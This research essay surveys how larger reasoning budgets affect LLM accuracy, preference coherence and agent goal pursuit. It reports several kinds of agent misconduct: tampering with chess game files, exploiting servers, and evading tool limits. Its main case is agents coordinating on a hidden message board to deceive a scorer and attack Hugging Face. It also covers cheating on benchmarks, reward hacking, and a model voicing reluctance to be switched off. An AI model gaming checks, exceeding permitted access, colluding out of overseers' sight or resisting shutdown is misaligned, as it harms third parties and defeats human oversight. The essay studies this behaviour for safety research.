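Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. The effect resembles search pathology in games.

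In the simplest task, a model reads that it has, say, an apple and an orange, and must answer how many fruits it has. Irrelevant probability statements or computer code appear between the description and the question. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 almost always answered two. With larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. It kept trying to use the irrelevant material. OpenAI's o3 was not distracted in the same way, and it became more accurate on the version with code.

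The o3 model did worse when a question looked like a famous puzzle. One such question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the models often recognised the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

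In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted grades less well. Showing the model other students' details and grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also had models attempt each question five times without requesting a reasoning budget, then ranked the attempts by length. On counting questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest attempts to 30% on the longest. It did not fall this way when the researchers requested larger budgets, which suggests that R1's long attempts were mostly a sign of confusion. Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods.

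On logic puzzles, too, accuracy fell more consistently with longer reasoning when no budget was requested than when one was. In its longest attempts, the model often tested too many possibilities and questioned deductions it had already made.

The researchers designed these tasks to find failures, and accuracy stayed high on several ordinary arithmetic tests. The results show that longer reasoning can make a model worse, but they don't measure how often this happens.

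### Attitudes to being switched off

Gema and colleagues also tested whether reasoning changes how models answer questions about their own survival. In a typical question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and it has to answer whether it is okay with that. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% or 72% for R1.

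Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any wish to survive. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to end but also questioned whether this reluctance was real or simulated. The models' answers to most other safety questions hardly changed with the budget or changed without a clear pattern.

These results don't show that added reasoning gives models a stronger drive to survive. Two of the three models show no such trend, and the questions measure only what a model says. The results also don't show whether Sonnet 4's attitude became more settled. An average of 47% could mean that it always accepts being switched off on 47% of the questions and never on the rest, or that it accepts about half the time on each question. The example from Hägele and colleagues, in which it kept changing its answer about being disconnected, shows that the second pattern holds for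 at least some questions.

### Preferences that fit together

A model can give the same answers every time and still have preferences that contradict one another, like the pizza customer's circular tastes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions by repeatedly asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

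They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

$$\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better such utilities predict choices not used to fit them, the more coherent the preferences are.

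The predictions became more accurate as models grew. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose between each pair at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

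This is some of the best evidence that more capable models have more coherent preferences, but it concerns training and size. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so the models did no written reasoning, and the study compared models with different weights. The prompt also hides what Thornley calls preferential gaps, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to name one.

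Later studies support parts of the result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. However, its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", and a model that states stable preferences may not act on them. A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), cites a study of everyday trade-offs, such as waiting longer for a discount, in which smaller and older models had less consistent preferences.

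### Does one ranking explain the choices?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the idea that a model has one ranking and applies it with some noise. If that were true, and the noise were the same for every outcome, the model's choices would obey *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this rule, a model that chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break the rule even though the preferences aren't circular.

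Every model in the study broke the rule more often than noise could explain, on every set of choices and even after controls for the wording and order of the options. This is strong evidence against a single ranking with equal noise. It is weaker evidence against the formula of Mazeika and colleagues, which lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula predicts that the model will choose x over y 92% of the time but x over z only 74% of the time, so a model with a single ranking can still break the rule.

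The two sets of findings are compatible, because one ranking can predict 94% of a model's choices while the other 6% follow a pattern that the ranking doesn't capture.

Language models' numerical judgments are also inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a book, that person should accept $10 to exchange the lamp for the book. The models' answers were so inconsistent in this respect that no single utility function could summarise them. The answers concerned someone else's preferences, so they don't show what the models themselves prefer, but they should still logically agree with one another.

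### Testing preferences at different budgets

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026, if any, seem to ask one model for the same preferences at several reasoning budgets and measure how consistent its answers are. The survival questions come closest, but they measure how often a model gives a certain answer, not whether its answers contradict one another. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, had the same model solve logic problems with and without written reasoning. The model was far more accurate with reasoning, but accuracy on logic problems doesn't measure preferences.

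The experiments on pooling can't fill this gap, because agreement between attempts is different from agreement between preferences. Suppose a model compares holidays by one consideration at a time, picked at random on each attempt:

| Consideration | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Camping | City break | Cruise |
| Things to see | City break | Cruise | Camping |
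| Rest | Cruise | Camping | City break |

Each consideration gives a sensible ranking, but the model's overall preferences are circular: it will choose camping over the city break two-thirds of the time, the city break over the cruise two-thirds of the time, and the cruise over camping two-thirds of the time. If a system asks the model each question 101 times and takes a vote, it will return these same circular preferences almost every time, because each majority answer will win more than 99.9% of the time.

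Longer reasoning might work better than a vote here. If the model considered cost, sights and rest together in every comparison and always gave them the same weights, its preferences would form a single ranking. But it might instead use the extra reasoning to argue at greater length for whichever consideration it mentioned first.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving one model the same comparisons at several reasoning budgets and counting the circular triples. It could also use a method from *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and varies one property of each, so that every step up should be an improvement. Preferring a lower step to a higher one would be a clear mistake, and the experiment could test whether more reasoning corrects it.

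## Whether larger inference budgets make agents pursue goals more persistently

A model's answers about holidays or paintings don't show what it will do when it has a task to finish. A larger inference budget lets a language-model agent take more actions, recover from more setbacks and try more approaches. To find out whether the agent also pursues its goal more persistently, researchers need a measure of goal pursuit.

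### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett argued that attributing a goal to a chess computer is justified when it helps predict the computer's moves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It compares a prediction that assumes the system is pursuing a particular goal with a random guess at the system's behaviour.

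An agent can have a goal and still be clumsy, so the first prediction can't assume perfect play. For each level of success the agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the behaviour that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Call the resulting set Π_U, where U is the goal. If at step t the agent observes s_t and picks action a_t from k_t options, its score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{k_t}\right)\right]$$

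In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it runs toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives "toward the cheese" a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. A coin flip's average is −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two options.

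Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the mouse's goal-directedness score. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a chess engine whose moves don't affect whether someone unplugs it scores zero for the goal of staying on.

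The maximum score requires a single best action. If Shannon's perfect player has four legal moves and three of them preserve the win, knowing that its goal is to win rules out only one move. The player then scores 0.29 out of a possible 1.39 for that decision.

By this measure, added search usually makes an engine more goal-directed. If a short search finds the better of two moves 80% of the time and a long one finds it 95% of the time, the score per decision rises from 0.19 to 0.49, and all of this gain comes from skill. The total also grows with the number of decisions. At 80% accuracy, 2,000 decisions add up to about 385, while 20 perfect decisions add up to only 14. An agent that works longer can therefore get a much higher total without behaving any differently at each step, so comparisons between budgets should use the score per decision.

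### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it has been given:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

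In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers first ask it only for the height of a block and record its errors. They then simulate which blocks it would choose in the full task if it measured them as carefully as it did when asked only for a height.

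Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulation gives 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it measures no worse in the full task than in the simple one.

Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so. The researchers ruled out text length as an explanation. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

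They also tested persistence more directly, with a 15-block tower that collapsed when it reached a certain height. The models could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that had scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more.

These results show that an agent may not use all of its budget. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped with plenty of measurements left, so a higher limit would have made no difference. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the evaluation excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to keep its answers short may score lower because it trades some accuracy for brevity, even if it pursues both consistently.

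A later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model that has to reach a goal on a grid. The model's internal activity contained a rough map showing its own position and the goal, along with plans several steps long. As the model reasoned, this activity contained less information about locations and more about the next action. Reasoning therefore changes how this model uses its goal, but this does not show whether more reasoning makes it keep trying for longer.

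### What a large budget can achieve

Agents now sustain much longer efforts than building a tower of blocks. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent worked the whole time, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century.

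This is sustained work toward one goal, which people chose, but the result doesn't show how persistent each agent was. If a controlling program keeps starting new agents, the group can look persistent even when each agent gives up after an hour. Similarly, a vote over many samples can look consistent even when the samples disagree.

### Conduct beyond the task

Agents with more ways to act have also done things nobody asked for. In 2025 the research group Palisade had language models play chess against a strong engine and let the models run commands on the computer. Some reasoning models altered the files that recorded the game instead of trying to win by legal moves. In the basic version of the test, OpenAI's o3 did this in most games, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

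Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports less dramatic conduct. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got at data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. In most of these cases, the model seems to have treated a restriction as an obstacle to its task instead of a reason to stop.

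A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. If they believed what they had been told, they were mistaken about their surroundings while pursuing the assigned goal, and more computation would only have helped them pursue it further. A search through about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

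### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of security exercises that each require an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

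Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such scorer, and the agents could have just submitted the flags.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The main motive was to understand the scorer or reach its code for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or the records of other agents for about 30. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

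Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical objections. One refused to take part. But over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it.

An agent's remaining budget affected what it did. The agent that started the main message board concluded after several hours that its task was impossible. It later passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. That second agent then organised the work of hundreds of others. It also had agents recruit others that were nearly out of budget for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run early for the sake of the group.

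These sacrifices make it hard to say what the agents were pursuing. Assuming that an agent wants to pass its own task, we can predict most of its early behaviour but not its decision to give up that chance. We can predict both if we assume it wants the group to find a way to pass. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain why they would pursue the group's success.

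About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". The model's persistence may explain why they took part, but the percentage is weak evidence for this unless we know how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. If 95% of all the agents were copies of this model, they were no more likely to take part than the others.

The 1,200 agents on the message board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. METR studied the records of agents that used the board and relied heavily on AI models to read them. Its investigation is therefore much better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often they do it.

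### Differences between models

These incidents differ from the earlier, simpler tests of language models in training, instructions, tools, tasks and budgets. Comparing models on the same tasks can rule out some explanations.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its own security tests, counting any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. AISI concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects cheating.

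The differences are much larger in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table includes the highest and lowest results.

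| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, so greater capability can't be what causes cheating here. Capability might help prevent it, since a model that can do a task honestly doesn't have to take a shortcut to complete it. But the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their low rates could equally be due to how those companies train their models.

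Budget is an unlikely explanation for most of the spread. Suppose every action had the same small chance of being a cheat, whichever model took it. For one model to cheat in 62.8% of runs and another in 0.8%, the first would need about 120 times as many actions per run:

$$\frac{\ln(1-0.628)}{\ln(1-0.008)}\approx 123$$

This estimate is rough because some scenarios tempt agents more than others. Still, a difference that large would be surprising on the same set of ordinary tasks.

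A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hard ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with several steps and tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within reach.

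The incidents fit this explanation. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. In AISI's most extreme case, where a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. A larger budget might therefore reduce cheating on hard but possible tasks, because the agent has time to find the honest solution, and increase cheating on impossible ones.

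### Instructions and training

Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) changed only the prompt, testing 22 models on the same 23 security tasks with each of three prompts and checking all 1,518 runs for cheating. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models an instruction not to cheat made cheating more common. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. Instructions therefore have a large effect on how agents pursue a goal but don't fully control it. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking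 in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes refer to such instructions in their reasoning while breaking them.

There is also direct evidence that training, by changing a model's weights, can change how it acts in situations unlike the ones it was trained on. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real programming tasks and studied what happened when it learned to cheat on them. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

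Shortly before METR began investigating the July incident, it called for inquiries into whether specific training runs had reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder. The investigation did not cover that question.

### Separating budget from training

The same experiment on inference budgets would give one model the same tasks, instructions and tools in every run, and randomly assign each run a different budget. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes longer chains of tasks as a stand-in for longer-running agents, but a longer chain also gives the agent more work, whereas a larger budget gives it more time for the same work.

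Counting the runs with cheating would not be enough. The table below compares two hypothetical models, assuming that each action has a 0.1% chance of being a cheat. One model stops after 40 actions, and the other continues until it reaches its limit.

| | Limit of 50 actions | Limit of 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 40 actions | 3.9% of runs | 3.9% of runs |
| Continues to the limit | 4.9% of runs | 86.5% of runs |

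With the higher limit, the persistent model cheats in far more runs, though it is no more likely to cheat at any given moment. The larger budget has no effect on the other model. The high rate requires both a model trained to persist and a budget that lets it continue, so comparing only the two models at the higher limit, or only the two limits for the persistent model, would reveal just one of the causes.

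To find out whether the budget changes an agent's tendency to persist, researchers could compare runs at the same point, such as the 40th action. By then, a run with a limit of 50 and a run with a limit of 2,000 have used the same amount of computation. The agents should behave alike on average if they don't know their limits, so any difference when they do know comes from planning around the remaining time, as the agents in the July incident seem to have done.

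Comparing early and late actions within long runs would instead test whether an agent becomes more determined as it works. The tasks would need to be solvable, because an agent with an impossible task will run out of honest approaches and may cheat for that reason alone. Measuring error incoherence wouldn't settle the question, since an agent can fail in different ways on two attempts while pursuing the same score.

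OpenAI's records of the July incident may already contain a rough version of this experiment. Some agents had identical tasks but different budgets, so investigators could check whether those with larger budgets were more likely to look for ways to cheat. They would have to exclude what happened after an agent found the message board, because the agents influenced one another from then on.

### Does extra inference create goals?

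These incidents can be read in two ways. Extra inference may create goal pursuit, so that an agent that only answers questions on a small budget starts to work toward outcomes of its own on a large one. Or training may give a model tendencies such as persistence, cooperation or a strong interest in its score, and a larger budget gives the model more opportunity to act on them.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Models differ enormously on the same tasks, and changes to training and instructions alter their behaviour in ways that a budget can't explain. The timing of the July incident also supports this reading. Agents began to help one another and look for ways to cheat within hours of the first message, and many that found the board later joined in almost immediately. Their projects took days to become large and well organised, but agents were willing to take part early on. Similarly,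 Anthropic does not believe that its model Claude Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals, but it has seen the model take misaligned actions to get work done.

The first reading is partly right about intermediate goals. ExploitGym's instructions didn't mention Hugging Face, passwords or a message board. The agents sought them because they seemed useful for getting a passing score, much as Omohundro's chess robot would steal resources to play more chess. An agent that stopped after ten minutes would not have got that far. Extra inference can therefore produce new aims that serve an existing one, and those aims may do more harm than the original task could. A longer search for a high score also has more chances to find a flaw in the scoring, as with best-of-n selection.

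If an agent kept pursuing an aim after it stopped being useful, that would be stronger evidence for the first reading. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to its target program. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.
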